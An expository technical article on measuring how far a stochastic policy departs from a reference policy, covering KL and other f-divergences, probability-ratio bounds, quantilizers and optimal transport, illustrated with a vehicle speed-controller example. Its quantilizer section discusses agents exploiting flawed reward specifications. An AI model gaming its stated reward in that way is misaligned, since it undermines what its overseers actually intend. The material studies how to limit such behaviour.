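# Distances between stochastic policies: measuring departure from a reference and the cost of switching

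## Policies and the references they are compared with

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, policies are often stochastic, meaning that they give a probability to every available action in each situation. Engineers often need to know how much a new policy differs from a *reference policy*, written $\pi_0$. This difference, under some stated measure, is the new policy's *departure* from the reference. Engineers may want to limit how much a single training step changes a robot's behaviour, keep a chatbot close to the model it started as, or decide whether a better traffic-light program is worth the disruption of installing it.

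### Decision processes

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, and the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $R(s_t,a_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, which depends only on the current state and action. For a controller that sets a vehicle's speed, the state might hold the present speed and the gap to the car ahead. The action is a change of speed, and the reward might increase with progress along the road and decrease with harsh braking.

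A stochastic policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ stands for the whole distribution over actions in that state. Later rewards count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. The expected return of a policy is the average discounted sum of rewards over the runs that the policy produces:

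$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The Q-function is the same average for runs that begin with a given action in a given state and follow the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

Where a policy takes the agent matters as much as what it does there. The *occupancy measure* covers both. It is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair, or, in the image that Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, use for it, the policy's statistical footprint. Write $p_t(s,a)$ for the probability that, at step $t$, the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Then

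$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\cdots\big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. The expected return is then the average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by $1-\gamma$. Some papers, including *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), build the factor into the return, so equivalent formulas from different papers can differ by a factor of $1-\gamma$. A measure of departure may compare two policies' action probabilities state by state or compare their occupancy measures.

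### Kinds of reference policy

During training, the most common reference is the policy's previous version. In trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm from 2015, the old policy generates experience, and the update may move the new policy only a limited distance from the old one. The new policy then becomes the reference for the next update, as *QUATRO* (2026) describes. The distance here measures how far one update moves the policy, which helps the engineer judge whether experience gathered under the old policy is still a reliable guide to the new one.

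*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a single update changes the policy of a deep Q-network (DQN), a game-playing agent that takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value. One update changed the preferred action in about 10 per cent of states. Practitioners expected much slower change. When the researchers asked more than 50 of them how many updates such a change would need, the median answer was 1,000. In the game Pong, preferred actions kept changing in about 5 per cent of states per update after the score had stopped improving, so a flat return does not show that the policy has stopped changing.

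Measuring slow drift requires a fixed reference, because a reference that moves with training misses small changes that add up. In language-model training, the fixed reference is typically a frozen copy of the model, taken after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and before any reinforcement learning, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). Distance from this copy shows how far reward training has changed the model's earlier behaviour. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, includes both a moving and a fixed reference in one objective. As *ETR* (2026) describes it, a clipping rule limits each step away from the old policy, while a penalty keeps the model near the frozen copy. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution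 differs from another.

The formula alone does not show which of these comparisons is being made. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the original GRPO measured its KL penalty against a reference such as the fine-tuned model, and that some iterative variants measure it against the current policy. Its own experiments trained from scratch, with no earlier model to protect, so they measured the penalty against the snapshot that had generated the latest data. Depending on the reference, the same penalty can guard against forgetting or against stale data.

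In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try out actions. The reference is the *behaviour policy*, which *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines as the distribution of actions observed in each state of the dataset. This policy exists even if the data came from several policies, though in practice researchers have to estimate it. Distance from it indicates how much the new policy relies on actions for which the dataset contains little evidence.

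When the reference is the policy now in service, the distance from it helps to estimate the cost of switching for the people and equipment that must adapt, which the operator weighs against the gain. *To Switch or Not to Switch?* (Ma, Yang and Szabó, 2024) gives the example of traffic lights, where a new control policy may move vehicles more efficiently but cause temporary congestion and require new hardware. In the paper's set-up, the old policy also generated all the available data, so it is both the policy to be replaced and the source of evidence about any new one. How well the data support a new policy is a separate question from how much the switch would disrupt road users.

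The last kind of reference is a policy that someone trusts. This trust can be narrow. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask only that the trusted policy avoid the particular bad outcomes of concern, and give randomly sampled humans as an example. Engineers can also build a trusted policy. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) does so from hand-written rules in simple environments, and from a neural network that imitates a well-performing controller in complex ones. For Laidlaw and colleagues, the reference marks the behaviour under which the reward function can be trusted. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a fair stand-in for short commuting times as long as cars drive roughly as people do, but it may not be if they drive very differently. In all these cases, the distance shows whether a new policy is leaving the range of behaviour in which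 there were grounds for trust, but only if the reference really is the trusted policy. Cohen and colleagues point out that the base model in language-model training merely predicts what trusted people would do, so a policy close to the model may still behave differently from those people.

None of these distances measures how good a policy is, since a policy can move far from its reference by improving on it, or stay close to a poor one.

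### Why the distance between weights will not do

Most modern policies are neural networks, each defined by a long list of numbers called weights or parameters. The length of the difference between two policies' lists measures how far apart their parameters are, not how differently the policies behave, though calculating it takes little computation and no data.

Very different weights can produce the same policy. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the transformations of a network's weights that leave its function unchanged. One is swapping two hidden units along with their connections. Another is rescaling the weights around ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. For example, if a unit computes $w_2\max(0,w_1x)$ with both weights equal to 1, raising $w_1$ to 100 and lowering $w_2$ to 0.01 gives the same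 output for every $x$. The two settings are about 99 units apart, and this distance grows without limit as the scaling factor increases. The last layer can also change without affecting the policy. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) gives the example of a DQN whose final bias terms shift so as to add the same constant to every action's Q-value, which leaves the ranking of the actions, and therefore the policy, unchanged.

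The opposite failure, in which a small change in weights has a large effect, is more dangerous. *Natural Policy Gradients In Reinforcement Learning Explained* (van Heeswijk, 2022) illustrates it with policies that draw actions from a bell curve and whose only parameters are the mean and standard deviation. Moving the mean from 0 to 1 is a change of length 1 whatever the standard deviation. But the old and new curves share about 87 per cent of their area when the standard deviation is 3, and only about 10 per cent when it is 0.3. The agent behaves much as before in the first case and does something else nearly every time in the second.

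In large networks, the size of a weight change is not enough to tell whether it will do serious damage or where behaviour has changed. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a few individual weights to zero in OLMo-1B, a language model with 1.28 billion parameters. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose 3,663-fold, and its accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from about 61 per cent to 27, close to guessing. Four other models collapsed similarly. In five further models, the researchers looked for such weights by size alone, and zeroing the ones they found had no measurable effect. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two versions of a code-writing model after different reinforcement learning. The squared weight change was nearly uniform across almost all of the 64 layers, but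 when the researchers exchanged layers between the versions, the middle half accounted for the whole shift in behaviour.

*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) studied policies trained by imitation and found good and bad ones very close together in parameter space, with reward changing by more than half its maximum between neighbouring training steps. The imitation error, which compares the policy's actions with the expert's, varied much more smoothly. Small differences in action had evidently grown over the course of an episode. The result counts against using distance between weights to compare policies, but it also suggests caution when comparing actions one state at a time.

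Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared weight distance and behavioural distance in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small network to classify digits and pictures of clothing, trained it further on digits alone, and tested which measure of change best predicted how much it forgot about clothing. The figures below are the shares of variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve explained.

| Measure of change | Variation accounted for ($R^2$) |
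|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |
| Weight changes scaled by their influence on the output | 0.58 |
| Share of output probability moved | 0.80 |
| KL from the original network | 0.96 |

Scaling each weight by its influence (the second row) is the obvious way to improve a crude weight distance, but it closed less than half of the gap. The behavioural measures do not predict as well everywhere. In Shenfeld and colleagues' own experiments with language models, the figure for KL fell to 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) pooled several language models, training methods and datasets, and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting. In some cases, a larger KL went with less forgetting. Behaviour is therefore the right thing to measure, but there is more than one way to measure it.

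### The speed controller

A small example brings out the choice. Suppose that in one particular state a vehicle's speed controller can leave the speed as it is, change it by 1 km/h, or change it by 10 km/h. The reference policy and two candidate replacements have these probabilities:

| Policy | 0 km/h | 1 km/h | 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference $\pi_0$ | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Policy A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
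| Policy B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Policies A and B both shift 0.40 of the reference's probability away from leaving the speed unchanged. A shifts it to a change that passengers would barely notice, while B shifts it to a jolt, raising the jolt's probability from 0.05 to 0.45. Have A and B departed equally from the reference?

An analyst who knows the reference only as the source of a dataset could argue that A and B are equally far from it. The records contain as few changes of 1 km/h as of 10 km/h, so both policies rely equally on actions with little data. The operator of a fleet that now runs on $\pi_0$ would find that answer absurd, because passengers feel the jolts. The analyst can use a measure that depends only on probabilities, but the operator needs one that also takes account of what the actions are.

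### What a measure consists of

Comparing the two distributions in a single state is only the beginning, because a policy covers many states. The state-by-state results have to become one number, usually through an average:

$$D(\pi,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[D_s\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

Here $D_s$ compares the policies in one state and $d$ weights the states. Schaul and colleagues use the share of probability moved as $D_s$ and take $d$ from the states that the agent met in training. *System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) measures how differently the robots in a team behave. It compares their action distributions by how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other, and collects the situations for the comparison by running the policies.

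How situations are weighted can matter as much as how the policies are compared in each one. Suppose that the controller switches to policy B at motorway entrances and follows $\pi_0$ everywhere else, and that entrances make up 1 per cent of its driving. The share of probability moved is 0.004 when averaged over all driving, but 0.40 on a test track with only entrances.

The formal properties a distance measure needs depend on its purpose. Bettini and colleagues want to bound the difference between two robots when they know only how far each is from a third. Their measure must therefore satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two robots cannot exceed the sum of their distances from the third. An operator who replaces a controller in several stages, and wants to use the departure recorded at each stage to bound the total, needs the same property. A training penalty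 that always compares the current policy with one frozen reference does not need it.

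## Comparing action probabilities in a single state

In a given state, the new policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, and the reference takes it with probability $\pi_0(a)$. Many common measures of departure use only these two lists of probabilities.

The simplest is the share of probability moved, known as the total variation distance (TV):

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0)=\tfrac12\sum_a\lvert\pi(a)-\pi_0(a)\rvert.$$

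Total variation (TV) is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of actions. For policy A of the speed controller, TV is $(0.40+0.40+0)/2=0.40$. Some papers, including *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015), leave out the factor of one half, so their values are twice as large.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The policy named first supplies the weights for the average:

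$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

For policy A, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ is $0.50\ln(0.50/0.90)+0.45\ln(0.45/0.05)+0.05\ln 1$, or about 0.695. Swapping the policies gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)=0.90\ln(0.90/0.50)+0.05\ln(0.05/0.45)+0.05\ln 1$, or about 0.419. Both values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

### The f-divergences

TV and both directions of KL belong to one family, the f-divergences. Each member starts from the ratio $t=\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$, which is 1 where the policies agree, 9 where the new policy takes an action nine times as often, and 0 where it has dropped the action. A convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ turns each ratio into a penalty, and the reference supplies the weights:

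$$D_f(\pi\Vert\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right).$$

The ratio is undefined for an action that the reference never takes. For such an action, Sason and Verdú's general definition adds $\pi(a)$ times the limit of $f(t)/t$ as $t$ goes to infinity, and this limit may be infinite.

Three other $f$-divergences are in common use. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$, is the sum over actions of $(\pi(a)-\pi_0(a))^2/\pi_0(a)$. The squared Hellinger distance, $H^2$, is half the sum over actions of $(\sqrt{\pi(a)}-\sqrt{\pi_0(a)})^2$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) is the average KL divergence of the two policies from their even mixture $m=(\pi+\pi_0)/2$, which is $\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert m)$.

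The table gives the value of each measure for A and B, and the percentage of that value that comes from the action whose probability rose from 0.05 to 0.45. The rest comes from the fall in the probability of "no change" from 0.90 to 0.50.

| Measure | $f(t)$ | Value for A and for B | Percentage from the raised action | Infinite when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | 0.40 | 50 | never |
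| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ | $t\ln t-t+1$ | 0.695 | 85 | $\pi$ takes an action that $\pi_0$ never takes |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$ | $-\ln t+t-1$ | 0.419 | 69 | $\pi$ never takes an action that $\pi_0$ takes |
| $\chi^2(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ | $(t-1)^2$ | 3.38 | 95 | $\pi$ takes an action that $\pi_0$ never takes |
| $H^2$ | $\tfrac12(\sqrt t-1)^2$ | 0.129 | 77 | never |
| JS | $\tfrac12\big[t\ln t-(1+t)\ln\tfrac{1+t}{2}\big]$ | 0.121 | 76 | never |

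The shape of $f$ determines what a measure penalises most. TV counts every unit of probability moved equally, wherever it goes. Chi-squared grows with the square of the ratio, so an action that was rare under the reference and has become common dominates the total. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ also emphasises such actions, but less strongly. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$ is the only measure in the table whose penalty grows without limit as $t$ falls towards zero, so it gives the most weight to actions that the new policy has nearly stopped taking. Neither candidate controller reduces an action that far, so even this measure gets most of its value from the raised action. Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon are less sensitive at both extremes and are bounded, $H^2$ by 1 and JS by $\ln 2\approx0.693$.

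The choice matters much less for small changes. If A had moved only 0.004 of the probability, the two directions of KL would be 0.000165 and 0.000161, both close to half of chi-squared. TV would have fallen by a factor of 100, but KL by a factor of about 4,000, because KL is roughly proportional to the square of the change when the policies are nearly equal.

Such tiny values are hard to compute. Amos (2026) points out in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* that the usual formula for KL adds positive and negative terms that can be far larger than their sum, so rounding errors can be larger than the result. The versions of $f$ in the table avoid this cancellation because no action contributes a negative amount. They give the same totals as plain $t\ln t$ and $-\ln t$, since adding a multiple of $t-1$ doesn't change the total when both sets of probabilities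 sum to one. Even with these versions, Amos constructs two slightly different distributions for which 32-bit arithmetic returns a KL of exactly zero. A computed KL of zero therefore does not prove that two policies are identical, though Amos did not measure the effect on training.

### Why A and B get the same values

Every measure in the table gives A and B the same value, and no other choice of $f$ would separate them. An f-divergence is a sum over actions in which each term depends only on the pair $(\pi(a),\pi_0(a))$. For policy A the pairs are (0.50, 0.90), (0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05). Policy B swaps A's probabilities for "1 km/h" and "10 km/h". The reference gives those two actions equal probability, so B has the same three pairs in a different order, and the sum is the same.

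If the reference gave the two actions unequal probabilities, the KL divergence would differ between the two policies, but the difference would depend on how rare each action was under the reference rather than on how uncomfortable it was for passengers. Suppose that the reference changed the speed by 1 km/h with probability 0.08 and by 10 km/h with probability 0.02. Moving 0.40 of the probability from "no change" to the 1 km/h change would give $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)\approx0.57$, and moving it to the 10 km/h change would give 0.98. If the reference had swapped these two probabilities, the KL values would also be swapped, even though the 10 km/h change would be just as uncomfortable as before.

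### The two directions of KL

The order of the policies in KL matters most when one of them never takes an action that the other sometimes takes. Suppose that the reference controller never changes the speed by 10 km/h, and a new policy does so once in a hundred decisions, with that probability taken from "no change". $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ is then infinite, because the ratio for the 10 km/h change has the reference's zero probability in its denominator. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$ is only about 0.01, because it averages over the reference's actions, which don't include that change. If the two policies trade roles, the two KL values swap. TV is 0.01 in both cases.

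An engineer who wants to keep a policy away from untried actions needs $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$, guards against losing behaviour that the reference had, but it also rules out any policy that always takes one action if the reference sometimes takes another.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, explain what this means for learning from a fixed dataset. If the reference never took an action, the data contain no information about that action's reward, and a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$ does not stop the learner from choosing it. The best policy may then be impossible to identify from the data. One remedy is to restrict the learner to actions that the reference takes.

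The directions also differ when the new policy is too simple to copy the reference. For example, the reference drivers might avoid an obstacle by steering one metre to the left or right, equally often and with little variation, while the new policy can only draw its steering from a single bell curve. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$ then produces a broad curve that covers both routes and peaks in the middle, where the obstacle is. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ produces a narrow curve over one of the routes. Researchers call the first behaviour mass-covering and the second mode-seeking. These are tendencies of restricted policies, because a policy that can match the reference exactly brings both divergences to zero.

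Researchers disagree about which direction of the KL divergence is "forward" and which is "reverse". Amos and Zhao and colleagues call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ the reverse KL, whereas Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, call it the forward KL. Writing out the order of the arguments avoids the confusion.

### Pinsker's inequality

A limit on KL is also a limit on TV. Pinsker's inequality states that

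$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0)^2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)}.$$

Because TV is symmetric, the inequality holds for KL in either direction. In the example, $2\times0.40^2=0.32$, which is below both 0.419 and 0.695. The smaller KL value alone implies that TV is at most 0.46, not far above the true value of 0.40.

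When KL exceeds 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality tells us nothing about TV, because its upper bound is then above 1, the largest value TV can take. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, gives a bound below 1 whenever KL is finite. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's bound is tighter up to a KL of about 1.594 nats, and the Bretagnolle-Huber bound is tighter beyond that.

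There is no general bound in the other direction. The controller that jolts once in a hundred decisions has a TV of 0.01 from a reference that never jolts, but an infinite $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$. Even if the reference jolts with some small probability, KL grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

If the reference gives every action a probability of at least $\eta>0$, then TV does bound KL from above, with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)\le(2/\eta)\,\mathrm{TV}^2$. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) includes this among its standard relations. With $\eta=0.05$, the bound for policies A and B is 6.4, roughly nine times their true KL. For a reference with thousands of actions, most of them very improbable, $\eta$ is so small that the bound has little practical use.

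### Bell-curve policies

For policies that draw their actions from a bell curve, the normal distribution $N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums. For a new policy $N(\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)$ and a reference $N(\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)$, van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give the formula

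$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)=\frac12\left(\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{\sigma_0^2}+\ln\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2}-1\right).$$

If the two standard deviations are equal, only the first term remains. Suppose the reference changes the speed by 0 km/h on average and the new policy by 1 km/h, both with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $\mathrm{KL}=1/(2\sigma^2)$, which is 0.5 at $\sigma=1$ and 50 at $\sigma=0.1$, even though the means stay 1 km/h apart. Bettini and colleagues use the same kind of example to argue for the Wasserstein distance, an optimal-transport measure. As $\sigma$ approaches 0, KL goes to infinity, but the Wasserstein distance remains equal to the gap between the means.

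A very large number is right for an analyst concerned only with the data, because the narrower reference almost never produces speed changes near 1 km/h.

KL partly reflects the distance between actions here, because the tails of the curves overlap, but it measures that distance in standard deviations. Moving the new mean to 10 km/h at $\sigma=0.1$ would raise KL from 50 to 5,000. TV would barely change, as it is already above 0.999999. Jensen-Shannon (JS) approaches its maximum in the same way. Zhu and colleagues note that when two distributions hardly overlap, a learner that relies on JS in training gets almost no signal about which way to move.

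KL can be very asymmetric even when two policies differ only in spread. If the reference has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the new policy has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ is about 47. If the two standard deviations are swapped, it is about 1.8.

### The largest probability ratio

All the measures so far add up contributions from every action, so a large relative change in the probability of one rare action can barely affect the total. As Amos notes, a small KL does not bound every probability ratio. Suppose the reference takes some action once in a million decisions and the new policy takes it once in a hundred. The action has become 10,000 times as likely, yet TV is 0.01 and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ is only about 0.08. If the action does a million units of harm and all the others do none, expected harm per decision rises from 1 unit to 10,000.

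The largest ratio responds to exactly this kind of change:

$$k=\max_a\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

Its logarithm is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, the highest-order member of a family that also contains KL. Van Erven and Harremoës show that members of this family never decrease as the order rises, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)\le\ln k$. A limit on the ratio therefore limits KL, but the converse does not hold. For A and B the ratio is $0.45/0.05=9$, and $\ln 9\approx2.20$ is well above the KL of 0.695. In offline reinforcement learning, the same ratio taken over all states is called concentrability, and Zhao and colleagues use it to describe how well a dataset covers a policy.

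The ratio gives a guarantee about harms that nobody has specified. Let $h(a)\ge0$ be the harm that action $a$ does. Since $\pi(a)\le k\,\pi_0(a)$ for every action,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]=\sum_a\pi(a)h(a)\ \le\ k\sum_a\pi_0(a)h(a)=k\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[h].$$

The engineer does not need to know $h$, only that the reference does little harm on average. No smaller factor would work for every possible harm, because all the harm might come from the action with the largest ratio. For example, if only jolts are harmful, policy B does nine times as much harm as the reference. Policy A does no more harm than the reference in that case, but its guarantee has the same factor of 9 because it must also cover the case where only the changes of 1 km/h are harmful.

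The argument works only if harm is non-negative. If good outcomes counted as negative harm, the reference's average harm could be zero even though some actions were disastrous, and multiplying zero by $k$ would give no protection. Separately, if two policies are normal distributions with equal spread and different means, the ratio grows without limit in one tail, so $k$ is infinite even when KL is 0.5.

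### Quantilizers

The ratio bound entered AI safety through Jessica Taylor's work on *quantilizers* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Taylor wanted an alternative to agents that maximise a stated goal, because the highest-scoring action may exploit whatever the goal leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as ranking actions by expected utility and picking at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

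Suppose the speed controller's stated goal rewards large changes of speed. A maximiser would always choose 10 km/h, 20 times as often as the reference does. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the top tenth of the reference's probability, made up of 0.05 for 10 km/h and 0.05 for 1 km/h, and chooses each action half the time. Both actions are 10 times as likely as under the reference.

Under a ratio limit of $k$, no policy has higher expected utility than the quantilizer with $q=1/k$. A policy maximizes expected utility by giving the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. A quantilizer assigns its probabilities in this way.

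*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows where the guarantee stops holding by splitting true performance into the stated reward and an unstated part. A quantilizer offers the best worst-case guarantee if the unstated part can only subtract from the stated reward, or can add no more than a fixed amount. It loses that advantage if the unstated part can add without limit. If the unstated part can add or subtract without limit, only exact imitation of the demonstrations keeps a guarantee.

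Carey also trained approximate quantilizers on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. They achieved better true performance than agents that maximised the flawed reward in all three. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball task.

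The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If that distribution already includes harmful actions, allowing them to become 10 times as likely may be far too much. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A ratio of 10 at each of five successive decisions can make a particular sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely as under the reference.

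## Transport costs between action distributions

The two lists of probabilities cannot distinguish policy A from policy B because they don't show how different the actions are. Optimal transport adds this information through a *ground cost* $c(a,a')$, which specifies the cost of replacing action $a$ with action $a'$. For the speed controller, a simple choice is the difference between the two changes of speed. Replacing "no change" with a change of 1 km/h then costs 1, and replacing it with a change of 10 km/h costs 10. The optimal-transport cost is the lowest total ground cost of moving the reference's probability to match the new policy's.

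### Couplings and the Kantorovich problem

A *coupling* is a complete plan for the move. It is a table whose entry $\Gamma(a,a')$ is the probability that moves from action $a$ under the reference to action $a'$ under the new policy. Each row must add up to the reference's probability for that action, and each column to the new policy's. Here is one coupling of the reference with policy A:

| From | to 0 km/h | to 1 km/h | to 10 km/h | Reference |
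|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 km/h | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10 km/h | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Policy A** | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | |

The 0.60 of probability on the diagonal stays in place and adds no cost. The other 0.40 moves at a unit cost of 1, so the total cost is 0.40. A coupling is also a joint distribution over pairs of actions, and its total cost is the expected cost of changing the first action in a pair into the second. Drawing the two actions independently also gives a valid coupling, but its total cost is 1.355 because it often pairs a jolt with no change, even though both policies jolt equally often.

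The Kantorovich problem is to find the cheapest coupling:

$$\mathrm{OT}_c(\pi_0,\pi)=\min_{\Gamma\ge 0}\sum_{a,a'}c(a,a')\,\Gamma(a,a'),\qquad \sum_{a'}\Gamma(a,a')=\pi_0(a),\quad \sum_{a}\Gamma(a,a')=\pi(a').$$

Gaspard Monge's 1781 version of the problem sends all the probability at a starting point to a single destination. That is impossible here, since the reference gives "no change" a probability of 0.90 and neither new policy gives any action that much. Leonid Kantorovich's 1942 version allows the probability to split, as *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) explains. This version is also a linear program, meaning that the total and the constraints are linear in the unknown entries.

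For policy B, the minimum cost is 4.0, which can be achieved by moving 0.40 of the probability directly from 0 to 10 km/h. Moving 0.35 from 0 to 10 km/h, 0.05 from 0 to 1, and 0.05 from 1 to 10 gives the same total. The minimum cost is therefore unique, even though more than one coupling can achieve it. Policies that are equally far from the reference under every f-divergence now have distances of 0.40 and 4.0.

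When the actions lie on a line and the cost of moving probability between two actions is the distance between them, the total transport cost is simpler to compute. It equals the absolute difference between the two policies' probabilities of an action at or below each point, integrated along the line. For policy B, this difference is 0.40 from 0 to 10 km/h, which gives 4.0. For policy A, it is 0.40 from 0 to 1 km/h and zero after that, which gives 0.40.

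If the ground cost is a distance, the optimal-transport cost is the Wasserstein distance $W_1$. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ uses the squared distance as the ground cost and takes the square root of the total. Squaring favours several short moves over one long one, so the second of the two plans above becomes better for B, with a total of 39.1 against 40. The distance $W_2$ is about 0.63 for A and 6.25 for B.

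Both are metrics. The triangle inequality holds because a plan from the reference to A, followed by a plan from A to B, is a valid plan from the reference to B. In $W_1$, the two stages cost 0.40 and 3.6, which add up to the direct cost of 4.0.

Total variation is the special case of minimum transport cost in which replacing any action with a different one costs 1. The most probability that can stay at an action is the smaller of the two policies' probabilities for it. The rest has to move at a cost of 1 per unit, so the minimum cost equals the share of probability moved. For A and B alike, 0.60 can stay and the cost is 0.40.

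The same reasoning bounds $W_1$ for other costs. At least TV must move, and each unit of it travels at least the shortest distance between two actions and at most the longest, so

$$d_{\min}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0)\ \le\ W_1(\pi,\pi_0)\ \le\ d_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0).$$

For the speed controller, a TV of 0.40 is compatible with any $W_1$ from 0.40 to 4.0. Policies A and B attain the two extremes.

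### Duality: the largest gap in an average

The optimal transport cost is defined as a minimum over shipping plans, but it can also be computed as a maximum over prices. *Computational Optimal Transport* describes an operator who must ship goods from warehouses to factories, and a vendor who offers to do this for a collection price at each warehouse and a delivery price at each factory. The operator accepts only if, on every route, the two prices add up to no more than the cost of shipping directly. Any shipping plan then costs at least as much as the vendor's bill, because it costs at least as much on every route. The highest bill the operator would accept equals the cost of the cheapest plan.

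When the ground cost is a distance $d$, a single function $g$ can supply both prices, and the result is Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality:

$$W_1(\pi,\pi_0)=\max_{g}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]\;:\;\lvert g(a)-g(a')\rvert\le d(a,a')\ \text{for all } a,a'\Big\}.$$

Functions that satisfy this limit are called 1-Lipschitz. In the example, the change of speed is one such function $g$. Its average is 0.55 km/h under the reference, 0.95 under A and 4.55 under B, so the gaps from the reference are 0.40 and 4.0. These gaps equal the costs of the plans found above. Since no gap can exceed the cost of any plan, this proves without a solver that those plans have the lowest possible cost.

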